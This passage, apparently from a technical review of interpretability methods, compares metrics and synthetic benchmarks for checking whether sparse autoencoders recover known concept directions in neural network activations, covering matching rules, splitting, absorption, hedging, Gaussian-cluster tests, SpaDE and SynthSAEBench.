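| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
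| Legal | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Past tense | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Matching each learned direction to its most similar concept pairs three directions with "French" and one with "legal", for an average similarity of 0.93. Matching each concept to its most similar direction pairs both "legal" and "past tense" with $w_4$, for an average of 0.80. One-to-one matching can use $w_4$ only once, and the best pairing assigns it to "legal". That leaves "past tense" with $w_3$, at 0.28, so the mean correlation coefficient is 0.69. The same dictionary looks excellent or mediocre depending on the rule, and only one-to-one matching makes it obvious that the dictionary has no separate direction for "past tense".

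*Uniqueness* detects the crowding around "French" directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the most similar true direction $i^*(j)$ for each latent $j$ and count how many different ones appear:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{|\{\, i^*(j) : j = 1, \dots, L \,\}|}{L}.$$

In the example, the four latents have only two different best matches, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. With only three concepts to match, the score could not have exceeded 0.75. The benchmark avoids this limit because it has 16,384 true features for 4,096 latents.

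The choice of matching rule does not always matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random seeds, and best-match and Hungarian matching selected almost the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. But both dictionaries came from the same training method. When latents are matched to true directions instead, many of them may be close to the same concept, as in the example.

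Two learned dictionaries could match closely because they started from the same random directions, regardless of what they learned in training. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a matched similarity of 0.895 between the random starting directions and the final directions of an SAE with 2,048 latents on the language model Pythia-160M. Comparing a dictionary with the true directions avoids this problem because the true directions don't depend on the random start.

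### Latents as detectors

A latent's direction comes from the decoder, but the encoder determines when it fires, so a latent can have a perfect direction and still be useless as a detector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from two TopK SAEs and 22 known features. In the better SAE, two of the 22 matched latents had similarities above 0.9999 but never fired in 500 samples that contained only their feature. In the other SAE, which was deliberately degraded, 17 of the 22 failed in this way.

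The F1 score combines precision and recall to measure how well a latent's firing matches a concept. Recall is the share of the concept's activations on which the latent fires.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent against the concept with the most similar direction, count any value above zero as firing, and average the scores over all latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the match as the best-correlated concept. Matching by correlation gives a higher score to a latent whose direction is closest to one concept but whose firing tracks another, because it scores the latent on a concept it detects.

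F1 depends on how common the concept is. A latent that fires on every activation scores 0.57 against a concept with a frequency of 40%, but only 0.02 against one with a frequency of 1%. Averaging F1 over latents also hides missed concepts, so a high mean is good evidence only if uniqueness is also high. In the example above, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ could all detect French well and produce a high mean F1 without any latent for "past tense".

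Labels for real networks rarely come with known directions or strengths. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two scores that require only a label for each image patch.

**Purity at $k$** is the share of the $k$ patches that activate a latent most strongly that have the same label. Beattie and colleagues set $k$ to 16. The metric suits concepts with a heavy tail, like those that Goldberg and colleagues found, because it excludes the overlapping bulk of the population. It doesn't measure recall, so a latent that fires only on the wheels of red buses could have a purity of 1 for "bus".

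**Coverage at a threshold $\tau$** is the share of concepts for which at least one latent has an average precision of $\tau$ or more. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Beattie and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.3.

That threshold is more lenient towards merging classes than towards splitting them. Suppose a latent fires on all patches of three equally common classes, in random order, and on nothing else. Its precision for each class is one third at every recall, so it counts as covering all three. If four latents divide one class equally without errors, each has an average precision only slightly above 0.25, and the class counts as missed unless it is common. Purity at 16 would be about 0.5 for the merged latent and 1 for each of the four pieces.

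### What the data can determine

No method can recover the scale or the order of concepts. Halving a direction and doubling its coefficient gives the same activation, as does renumbering the concepts:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{s_i}\,(s_i d_i).$$

Cosine similarity removes the scale, and matching removes the order. The remaining question is whether the data determine everything else, a property called *identifiability*.

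If the coefficients are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the answer is no. Let $D$ have the true directions as its columns, let $c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ hold the coefficients, and let $R$ be any rotation. Then

$$x = Dc = (D R^\top)(R c),$$

and the rotated coefficients $Rc$ are again independent Gaussians with equal variance. The dictionary $DR^\top$ therefore explains the activations exactly as well as $D$. With French and legal text, a rotation by 45 degrees would replace the two directions with their sum and difference, and no amount of data could show which pair was right. Each has a similarity of 0.71 with both true directions if those are orthogonal, so the mean correlation coefficient would be 0.71 for a method that had modelled the data perfectly. Unequal variances would let PCA find the true axes, but only if the true directions are orthogonal.

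Non-Gaussian coefficients break this tie. Suppose each concept is independently on for 1% of activations and off for the rest. The kurtosis along a true direction is then about 98, as in the earlier example of a single feature. Along the diagonal between two orthogonal directions, it is only about 50, because a sum of independent parts is closer to a Gaussian than the parts are. A method that looks for the least Gaussian projections would therefore select the true directions over the diagonal.

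Comon proved the general result in 1994, as Squires and Ravikumar recount. If the concepts are independent, mix linearly, do not outnumber the dimensions, and include at most one with Gaussian coefficients, the data determine the directions up to order and scale. Real networks probably have more concepts than dimensions. In that case, the theorem on sparse sums gives the same guarantee without requiring the concepts to be independent. It requires, as the opening section explained, that each activation contain few concepts, that the directions be sufficiently independent, and that every combination of concepts be possible.

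Non-Gaussian shape therefore harms a Gaussian mixture but helps a method that looks for directions. The mixture needs extra components to fit a heavy tail or several clumps, while the direction-finding method uses the same tails and clumps to distinguish true directions from rotated ones. Inside a perfectly Gaussian component, the individual axes are as arbitrary as in the rotated example.

Class labels can help where shape does not. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) assume that each input has a known class and that classes involve different sets of concepts. For example, sharks and turtles share "ocean" but differ in "shell". They prove that if the classes differ enough, one can recover the class-related concepts even when the mixing is nonlinear. The recovery is only up to order and a separate transformation of each concept, which may stretch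 its scale unevenly. An ordinary correlation would then fall below 1 for a perfect answer, while a rank correlation would stay at 1 if the transformation preserves the order of values. The method is not fully unsupervised because it needs class labels.

Hierarchies remain a problem even with sparse, noiseless data. Suppose buses produce the activation $v + b$ and other vehicles produce $v$, with $v$ and $b$ at right angles. The dictionaries $\{v, b\}$ and $\{v, v + b\}$ both reconstruct every activation, but the first uses two latents for a bus, while the second uses only one for any vehicle. Training for sparsity therefore favors the second dictionary, even though its vehicle latent does not activate on buses.

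### Splitting, absorption and hedging

SAE researchers have names for three common ways in which a learned dictionary departs from the true one.

**Splitting** divides one concept among several latents, for example when a dictionary has separate latents for French novels, French contracts and French recipes but none for French. Each latent has low recall, and uniqueness falls because they share a best match, but purity can stay perfect. The mean correlation coefficient may not change either if other latents match the remaining concepts, since it includes only the best of the split latents.

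In **absorption**, a specific latent takes over some cases of a general one, as happened with the buses and, earlier, with "Lily". *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty and says that it gets worse in wider dictionaries.

Absorption lowers average scores only slightly. In the bus example, the general direction is exactly right and the specific one has a similarity of 0.71 with $b$, so the mean correlation coefficient is 0.85. If a fifth of all vehicles are buses, the vehicle latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, while the bus latent has an F1 of 1. Measuring recall separately for the specific cases reveals the error, because the vehicle latent's recall on buses is zero.

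**Hedging** merges correlated concepts into one latent. It occurs when the dictionary is too narrow to give each concept its own latent, and Chanin and colleagues trace it to the reconstruction error. They trained an SAE with a single latent on activations built from two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the latent correctly learned $f_1$, the more frequent one. They then made $f_2$ occur only with $f_1$, in 20% of the cases where $f_1$ was active. The latent now pointed partly towards $f_2$, and its similarity to $f_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity to $f_1$.

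When $f_1$ is on, the activation is $f_1$ in 80% of cases and $f_1 + f_2$ in the other 20%. Ignoring the bias, the single direction that minimizes squared error is roughly $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$. Compared with $f_1$ itself, this direction adds a small error in the common case but reduces the large error in the rare case.

Weaker correlations had similar effects. When $f_2$ could also occur alone but was twice as likely with $f_1$ present, hedging occurred with a weak sparsity penalty but not with a strong one. When $f_2$ was less likely with $f_1$ present, the latent learned a *negative* component of $f_2$, and a stronger penalty did not help. For both kinds of correlation, an SAE with two latents learned the true features.

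Hedging is easy to miss in a matching score. In the hierarchical test, the latent still has a similarity of about 0.97 with $f_1$, and dividing by the smaller dictionary size hides that $f_2$ has no latent. The rest of the similarity table is more informative because it shows the latent's second-largest similarity, 0.24 with $f_2$. The F1 score helps detect hedging only if the concepts sometimes occur apart, so that the latent can fire faintly on the wrong one.

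| Error | Scores that reveal it | Scores that can stay high |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Uniqueness, recall, coverage | Purity, mean correlation coefficient |
| Absorption | Recall on the specific cases | Precision, purity, mean correlation coefficient |
| Hedging | Second-largest similarity; precision if the concepts occur apart | Uniqueness, purity, mean correlation coefficient |

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in real language models, where no table of true directions exists. They reasoned that a new latent should draw its own concept out of the old latents that had been hedging. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training both with and without them, and took the difference $\delta_i$ between the two resulting directions of each old latent $i$. The *hedging degree* is

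$$h = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}}) \rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}}) \rVert \Big),$$

where $\text{Proj}$ projects onto the space that the 64 new directions, or 64 random ones, span. In Gemma-2-2b, the degree was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, and it never reached zero, even with 65,536. The random baseline may be too low, however. New latents and ordinary training noise both tend to follow directions in which the activations vary most, so some of the remaining $h$ in wide SAEs may not be hedging.

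No SAE width therefore avoids both hedging, which affects narrow SAEs, and absorption, which affects wide ones. The small inner dictionaries in Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but, according to Chanin and colleagues, hedge more because they are so narrow.

### Rediscovering the classes of ADE20K

Beattie and colleagues tested four methods on ADE20K, a set of images in which people have labelled every region with a class such as "person" or "toilet". They cut each image into 256 patches and recorded activations from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The four methods were an SAE, k-means, PCA and semi-non-negative factorisation, which requires non-negative coefficients but allows directions of any sign. All four learned from activations on a different image set, ImageNet, without using the ADE20K labels.

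For each of the 151 classes, the team then trained classifiers that each used a single latent, cluster or component, and kept the classifier with the lowest loss. The table shows reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the mean, and three measures of how well each method recovered the classes. Mean average precision is the average precision for each class, averaged over all classes.

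| Method | Reconstruction error | Mean average precision | Purity at 16 | Coverage at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.618 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.352 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.363 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| SAE | 0.211 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |

The SAE covered about 40 of the 151 classes, PCA and the factorisation about 12 each, and k-means only four. But k-means had the highest purity in the study's table, which contradicts the claim in the text that the SAE had better purity than the other methods.

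The results probably disagree because k-means split each class across many clusters. It had 16,384 clusters, or about 108 per class. If all clusters were the same size and all classes were the same size, a perfectly pure cluster would contain about 1% of its class, and its average precision would be far below 0.3. The low coverage of k-means is therefore weak evidence about whether its clusters were meaningful. A run with a few hundred clusters would have been a fairer test of whether k-means can find these classes. Splitting probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the best cluster for "person" responded to roads.

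PCA had a different handicap because it offered only 256 components to match against each class, while the SAE offered 16,384 latents, and the best of many candidates tends to score higher. Beattie and colleagues also used the labels to choose the best layer for each method and the best SAE from a grid of settings, based on classifier loss on ADE20K's training images. They then reported results on separate images. Without labels, they could not have made those choices. Even so, the SAE's coverage was more than three times that of any alternative, and selection alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

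Which SAE was best also depended on the measure. A Matryoshka SAE had the highest purity, 0.808, although its reconstruction error, 0.702, was worse than k-means's. Combining Matryoshka training with TopK lowered purity to 0.788 but gave the highest mean average precision, 0.389, and covered 0.576 of the classes, or about 87. When the team applied the same training method to another vision model, Perception Encoder, reconstruction improved but coverage fell to 0.092. A dictionary's score therefore depends on how the network represents the classes as well as on the method.

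On FishVista, a set of fish images with ten labelled body parts, the combined SAE had a coverage of 0.7 but a purity of only 0.501. It found common parts more reliably than rare ones. Purity averages over every latent, including the many that may respond to colour, texture or background, which have no labels. Coverage uses only the best latent for each labelled part, so a dictionary can have high coverage even if most of its latents match no labelled part.

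## Tests built from Gaussian clusters of adjustable difficulty

A low score on real activations may be due to the method, the labels or the network. Artificial clusters rule out the labels and the network, because the experimenter decides where each concept lies. Hindupur and colleagues used such clusters to test the claim that an SAE's encoder determines which arrangements of concepts its latents can pick out.

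### Encoder shape and concept arrangement

The claim concerns the region of activation space in which a latent fires, called its *receptive field*. A ReLU latent with encoder weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ fires wherever

$$w_i^\top x + b_i > 0.$$

This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU threshold shifts the boundary but leaves it flat. A TopK latent fires when its reading is among the $k$ largest. Without biases, the ranking of the readings $w_i^\top x$ depends only on the direction of $x$, so the latent's receptive field consists of wedges that widen from the origin.

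A latent is specific to a concept only if its receptive field covers that concept's population and excludes those of other concepts. This is the reason for the assumptions about flat boundaries and angles mentioned in the opening section.

Hindupur and colleagues derive these shapes from a common form. Each encoder applies a linear map and then moves the result to the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines two such steps. *AbsTopK* (2025) instead derives the same three functions as single steps of a sparse coding algorithm, each with its own sparsity penalty.

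A small example in two dimensions shows where half-spaces fail. Place three clusters at distance 1 from the origin, in the directions 0°, 120° and 240°, and three more at distance 3, in the directions 60°, 180° and 300°. The inner cluster at $(1, 0)$ lies inside the triangle of outer centres, so its centre is a weighted average of theirs:

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac49\,(1.5,\ 2.6) + \tfrac49\,(1.5,\ {-2.6}) + \tfrac19\,({-3},\ 0).$$

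The reading $w^\top x + b$ at $(1, 0)$ is the same weighted average of the readings at the three outer centres. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so for any choice of $w$ and $b$, a latent that fires at $(1, 0)$ must also fire at one or more of the outer centres.

The difficulty depends on the ratio of the two distances. If the inner clusters moved out from 1 to 2, they would lie outside the triangle, and a half-plane could isolate each of them. This becomes possible once the inner distance exceeds half the outer one.

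### The separability test

Hindupur and colleagues used this layout, with a million points per cluster and a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each direction. They trained SAEs with 128 latents at a range of sparsity levels and calculated the F1 score of each latent as a detector of each cluster.

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster, but their F1 for an inner cluster never exceeded 0.5. A higher score is geometrically possible, because a half-plane can contain one inner and one outer cluster while excluding the other four, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A latent that fires on the target and two other clusters has an F1 of 0.5. This fits another result from the same test, where the ReLU and JumpReLU codes for three of the clusters were so similar that an algorithm that groups similar codes put all three together.

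Training put little pressure on the SAEs to do better. It rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not specificity, and three non-negative directions are enough to reconstruct every point in a plane. All the designs ended with similar reconstruction errors, so the training objective did not reflect the difference in F1.

TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster. In principle, it could have isolated all six clusters if $k$ were 1 and one latent pointed at each centre. Each latent would then fire in its own 60-degree wedge, and over 99.9% of activations would fall in the right wedge. But the smallest $k$ in the experiment was 4, twice the number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also report that TopK learned a redundant solution, in which two latents served as axes for all the data. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether TopK can find concepts that differ in angle.

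### The intrinsic-dimension test

The second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Their subspaces were nested, so the 14 directions in which the second cluster varied included the six of the first. Each cluster varied equally in every direction within its subspace, and all five had the same total variance.

TopK SAEs, which activate a fixed number of latents $k$, explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. An SAE with $k = 32$ reached 80% on the 30-dimensional cluster but not on the 62-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all clusters at most settings, but some latents in their denser versions fired on several concepts.

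The results establish only an approximate match between $k$ and dimension. Hindupur and colleagues tried only powers of two for $k$, and each cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two. For the 62-dimensional cluster, the required $k$ could be anywhere from 33 to 64.

Geometry doesn't require $k$ to exceed the dimension either. In a round Gaussian cluster, about 32% of an activation's coordinates lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and those coordinates contain 80% of the variance. A TopK dictionary with two latents for each axis, one per sign, could therefore explain 80% of the variance in the 62-dimensional cluster with about 20 active latents, ignoring the position of the cluster's centre. The SAEs had 512 latents, enough for such a dictionary, but training did not find it. The result therefore applies to trained TopK SAEs rather than to everything the design can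 represent.

The clusters also differed in variance per direction, because the experiment kept their total variance equal. The 6-dimensional cluster had 21 times as much variance in each direction as the 126-dimensional one. A version with equal variance per direction would show how much of the effect comes from dimension alone.

### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

The argument also works in reverse: someone who knows how concepts are arranged can design an encoder to match. Hindupur and colleagues designed one, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), for concepts that no flat boundary separates and that differ in dimension. Each latent has a *prototype* $w_i$, a point in activation space, and fires according to how close the activation is to it:

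$$z = \operatorname{sparsemax}\!\big({-\lambda}\,\lVert x - w_1\rVert^2,\ \dots,\ {-\lambda}\,\lVert x - w_m\rVert^2\big).$$

*Sparsemax* returns the vector nearest to its input whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. It subtracts the same number from every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the remaining entries sum to one. The scale $\lambda$ is learned, and larger values give sparser codes.

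Suppose each of the six clusters has a prototype at its centre and $\lambda = 1$. An activation at $(1, 0)$ has a squared distance of 0 from its own prototype and 3 from the nearest other prototypes. Only its own latent fires, because every other squared distance is larger by at least $1/\lambda$. Halfway between two inner centres, the two corresponding latents each fire at strength one half. A receptive field can therefore surround a cluster, and the number of active latents can vary between activations.

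SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both inner and outer clusters, though it appeared to split one cluster into two. In the dimension test, SpaDE's number of active latents followed the intrinsic dimension almost exactly at one setting, and each latent stayed specific to one concept in both sparse and dense versions. A later design, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), also uses sparsemax to let the number of active latents vary.

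The separability test favours SpaDE because the clusters are exactly what a distance-based method needs. The closest pair of centres is 1.73 apart, nearly 12 standard deviations. K-means, which was not part of the comparison, would also have scored almost exactly 1 on all six clusters from good starting centroids. The resemblance goes further, since SpaDE's training adds the penalty

$$\sum_i z_i\, \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2,$$

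which equals the k-means objective when only the nearest prototype's latent fires. The result does show that half-spaces fail where compact regions succeed. It does not show that SpaDE is better than ordinary clustering, or that it would cope with populations that overlap.

Co-occurrence is a harder problem for this design. Suppose the prototypes are at the French direction $f = (1, 0)$, the legal direction $\ell = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the origin. The French contract at $(1.6, 0.8)$ is equally far from $f$ and $\ell$, so both latents fire with a strength of one half, as they should. But if the decoder uses the prototypes as its directions, it reconstructs the contract as $(0.8, 0.4)$, only half the correct length. A fourth prototype at the contract itself would remove both the reconstruction error and the distance penalty. Training therefore favours a separate latent for "French contract", the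 same split that k-means produces.

Hindupur and colleagues prove that weights that sum to one can express any sparse combination if the data are rescaled and the dictionary includes an all-zero vector. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that the distance encoder will choose them. They acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, that SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and that it may produce overly specialised latents.

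### From clusters to trained networks

Hindupur and colleagues next trained two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order. The concepts were parts of speech, which formed visible clusters in the models' activations. The best SpaDE latents had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. TopK also needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring its error below 5% of the variance.

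The results for the other SAEs were the best from a range of settings, whereas SpaDE kept a regularisation strength chosen on the Gaussian clusters. SpaDE's advantage in this experiment is therefore unlikely to come from better tuning.

The last experiment used images from ten classes, such as "tench" (a fish) and "gas pump". Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 latents on activations from the vision model DINOv2. SpaDE had the most specific latents in every class and an F1 score of 1 in four of them. Some latents also seemed to respond to parts of objects, such as fins, hands and dogs' ears, or to the background.

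The scoring can undervalue those latents because each image is labelled with only one class. A latent that detects fins perfectly would score poorly against "tench", because most of a tench is not fin, and a latent for hands would score poorly against all ten classes. In both experiments the labelled concepts still exclude one another, since each word has one part of speech and each image one class. The activations are more realistic than Gaussian clusters, but the labels suit a method that divides the space into compact regions.

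Surrounded clusters may also be rarer in real activations than in a plane. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any one of up to $d + 1$ centres in general position from the rest, so none is surrounded. Ignoring the spread around their centres, ten image classes in 768 dimensions could easily be separable in this way. If clusters lie in random directions from the origin, a cluster near the origin is likely to be surrounded once the others number well over twice the dimensions, which could happen in a network with many concepts. Circular concepts don't automatically create the problem. A half-plane can cut off each of seven days on a circle, and only something inside the circle would be surrounded.

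### Combining latents and relaxing the assumptions

A surrounded cluster can be recovered from a ReLU SAE even if no single latent isolates it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions using the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points. For a finite sample, one ReLU latent can isolate a concept if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all the other activations. A group of latents that must all fire together can isolate it if and only if the concept's hull contains no other activations. The surrounded cluster fails the first condition but meets the second, because three latents that each fire on a half-plane can together enclose it in a triangle.

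One test used eight separate clusters in two dimensions, each with uniform rather than Gaussian density. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven combined. The F1 of a TopK SAE rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three combined.

These figures are optimistic because Zhang and colleagues used the labels to rank the latents and reported the best of ten training runs. A researcher without labels would not know which seven latents to combine. Still, the results show that an SAE with a low single-latent F1 may encode the concept in a combination of latents.

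A second dataset had twelve partly overlapping clusters, with points in an overlap belonging to both concepts. The scores also counted firing in the empty space around the clusters as an error. For a concept that overlapped one other, combining four ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.710 to 0.928. For a concept that overlapped three others, the best combination had five latents and reached only 0.626, up from 0.283.

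In this dataset, points with both concepts lie where the two concepts' regions intersect. Most SAEs are based on a model in which concept vectors add, which puts such points somewhere else. In that model, a French contract is further from the origin than either a French novel or an English contract, and need not fall inside either of their clusters.

The overlapping data also produced an apparent hierarchy between concepts whose labels had none. Zhang and colleagues took all the latents that fired on every example of a concept and found the region where these latents fired together. For concepts near the centre, this region contained 92–95% of the neighbouring concept further out, while the outer concept's region contained only 70–73% of the inner one. Someone looking only at which latents fired might conclude that the outer concept was a subtype of the inner one.

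TopK did relatively better on real activations than in the Gaussian test. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 activations for ten image classes and on text embeddings of reviews with one to five stars. For 12 of the 15 concepts, a single TopK latent gave the best F1 from either design. They tried a much wider range of $k$ and dictionary sizes than Hindupur and colleagues, in spaces of 768 and 1,536 dimensions, but did not test SpaDE.

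In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) let concepts co-occur and take non-Gaussian shapes. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments, in 128 dimensions and made each activation by adding points from a few of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and measured how well a small fixed group of latents could reconstruct each shape.

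Reconstruction from these small groups was best near $k = 4$. With a smaller $k$, unrelated groups of latents each covered part of a shape, and with a larger one, many redundant latents fired on every point. Even the best of these results would fail under a cluster-style score based on one latent per concept, since a circle needs several. The experiment used only TopK, so it does not show whether distance-based encoders can handle sums. On days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, however, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK latents divided the space by angle and ReLU latents by flat boundaries, as the theory of receptive fields predicts.

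Grouping latents after training may recover some of what single latents miss. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clustered the latents of a TopK SAE trained on the activations of a small model, which encoded five components along shared directions. Each component corresponded to a different cluster, but on average the clusters predicted only 61% of the variation in the components' states.

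### Which settings to vary

A useful generator has a separate control for each source of difficulty. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) has a simple example, made for a different purpose. A point from class $c$ is

$$x = P\,Q_c(\mu_c + \varepsilon),$$

where the scale of the centres $\mu_c$ sets the separation, the noise $\varepsilon$ can have a different variance in each direction, $Q_c$ rotates each class differently, and $P$ places the result in a larger space. The intrinsic dimension is the length of $\mu_c$. This generator still produces exclusive Gaussian classes, so a test of discovery methods would need further controls.

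| Setting | Hindupur and colleagues' clusters | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Closest centres 12 standard deviations apart in the plane | Two or three standard deviations |
| Arrangement | Inner distance a third of the outer | Ratios on both sides of one half |
| Spread | Equal in every direction of a cluster's subspace | One wide direction unrelated to any concept |
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 to 126, with variance per direction changing too | The same range, with equal variance per direction |
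| Shape | Gaussian | Heavy tails, rings, several clumps |
| Frequency | Equal | Some concepts on 1% of activations or fewer |
| Co-occurrence | None | Chosen pairs occurring together at known rates |

Changing one setting at a time would show which assumption a method depends on. Each result should appear with the best possible score, because some settings lower that score for every method. If the standard deviation in the six-cluster test rose from 0.15 to 0.58, the inner clusters would be three standard deviations apart. Assigning each activation to its nearest true centre would then give an F1 of about 0.87 for an inner cluster, so a method that scored 0.85 would be close to the best possible. Every comparison should also include k-means and a Gaussian mixture, since a new encoder that only matches them on exclusive clusters has shown no advantage over ordinary clustering.

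Co-occurrence is the hardest setting to add to a cluster generator because every combination of concepts needs its own cluster. A simpler method is to generate each concept's contribution separately and sum the results, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do for thousands of features at once.

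## Tests built from sparse sums of overlapping features

SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds each activation by adding the directions of its active features. The features far outnumber the dimensions, so their directions must overlap.

### Earlier toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers chose the features of artificial inputs and let training determine each feature's direction. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun later started from known directions and tried to recover them with sparse coding. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the technique worked on simulated data but worked poorly on real models.

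Most later tests stayed small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to toy experiments with fewer than ten independent features. They also point to separate setups for hierarchy and correlation, which differ too much to compare SAE designs across them. SAEs can miss most features even when the features are independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four designs explained 71% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

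### The generator

SynthSAEBench generates each activation in four steps. It extends a standard dictionary-learning model in which each feature switches on independently and then takes a random strength.

The first step decides which features fire. The generator draws one Gaussian number $g_i$ per feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i) \,\right].$$

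The threshold sets the feature's frequency $p_i$. A threshold of 2.33 gives a frequency of 1%, because a standard Gaussian exceeds 2.33 one time in a hundred. The matrix $\Sigma$ correlates the Gaussian numbers, so some pairs of features fire together more or less often than they would if they were independent, without changing how often each feature fires.

A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries, so the generator builds it from 25 shared factors, $\Sigma = FF^\top + \operatorname{diag}(\delta)$, where $F$ has one row per feature and one column per factor. Two features correlate if they respond to the same factors.

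The second step gives each firing feature a strength from a Gaussian with negative values set to zero:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The third step applies the hierarchy. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, so "bus" drops to zero unless "vehicle" is active. If several children of one parent would fire together, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the others. It then multiplies that child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean. If "vehicle" has a strength of 6 and a mean of 5, "bus" increases by 20%.

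These rules would make children much rarer than intended, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. If "bus" should fire on 1% of activations and "vehicle" fires on 10%, the first step draws "bus" with a probability of about 10%, and the parent rule reduces that to 1%. The generator also corrects for competition between siblings. Both corrections are approximate because they ignore the correlations from the first step.

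The last step adds the directions, weighted by their strengths, and a small constant vector $b$:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

### The standard setting and its controls

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 fire on each activation. Firing frequencies follow a power law, limited to between 0.05% and 40%, and mean strengths fall from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest. The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 are not in any tree.

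The directions start as random unit vectors, and an optimiser then pushes them apart. It can achieve little at this size, since no arrangement of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions has a root-mean-square cosine more than about 2% below the random value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the remaining overlap by the *mean maximum cosine*, the absolute cosine of each feature with its closest neighbour, averaged over features. It is about 0.15. For $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, a rough estimate is $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$, or 0.16 here. (The published approximation omits the factor of 2 and gives 0.11.)

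The generator has a separate control for most sources of difficulty:

| Control | Standard setting | Overlap it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation scale and rank | 0.1 and 25 | Co-occurrence |
| Parent–child rule | 128 trees | Co-occurrence, which it forces |
| Mutual exclusion | All siblings | Co-occurrence, which it prevents |
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 and 768 | Direction overlap, and population overlap through cross-talk |
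| Pushing directions apart | 100 steps | Direction overlap |
| Firing frequencies | 0.05% to 40% | Population overlap, through the number of features active at once |
| Mean strength | 4 to 5 | Population overlap |
| Spread of strength | Typically about 0.5 | Population overlap |

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. About 25 of the 34 features active on a typical activation are among the 4,096 most frequent, so even a good solution leaves about nine without a latent of their own.

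The test compares only SAEs. K-means would work poorly on these activations because any two rarely share more than a few of their 34 features, so the activations seldom form natural groups.

### How much noise the other features add

Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus cross-talk from every other active feature:

$$d_i^\top x = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\, d_j^\top d_i + d_i^\top b.$$

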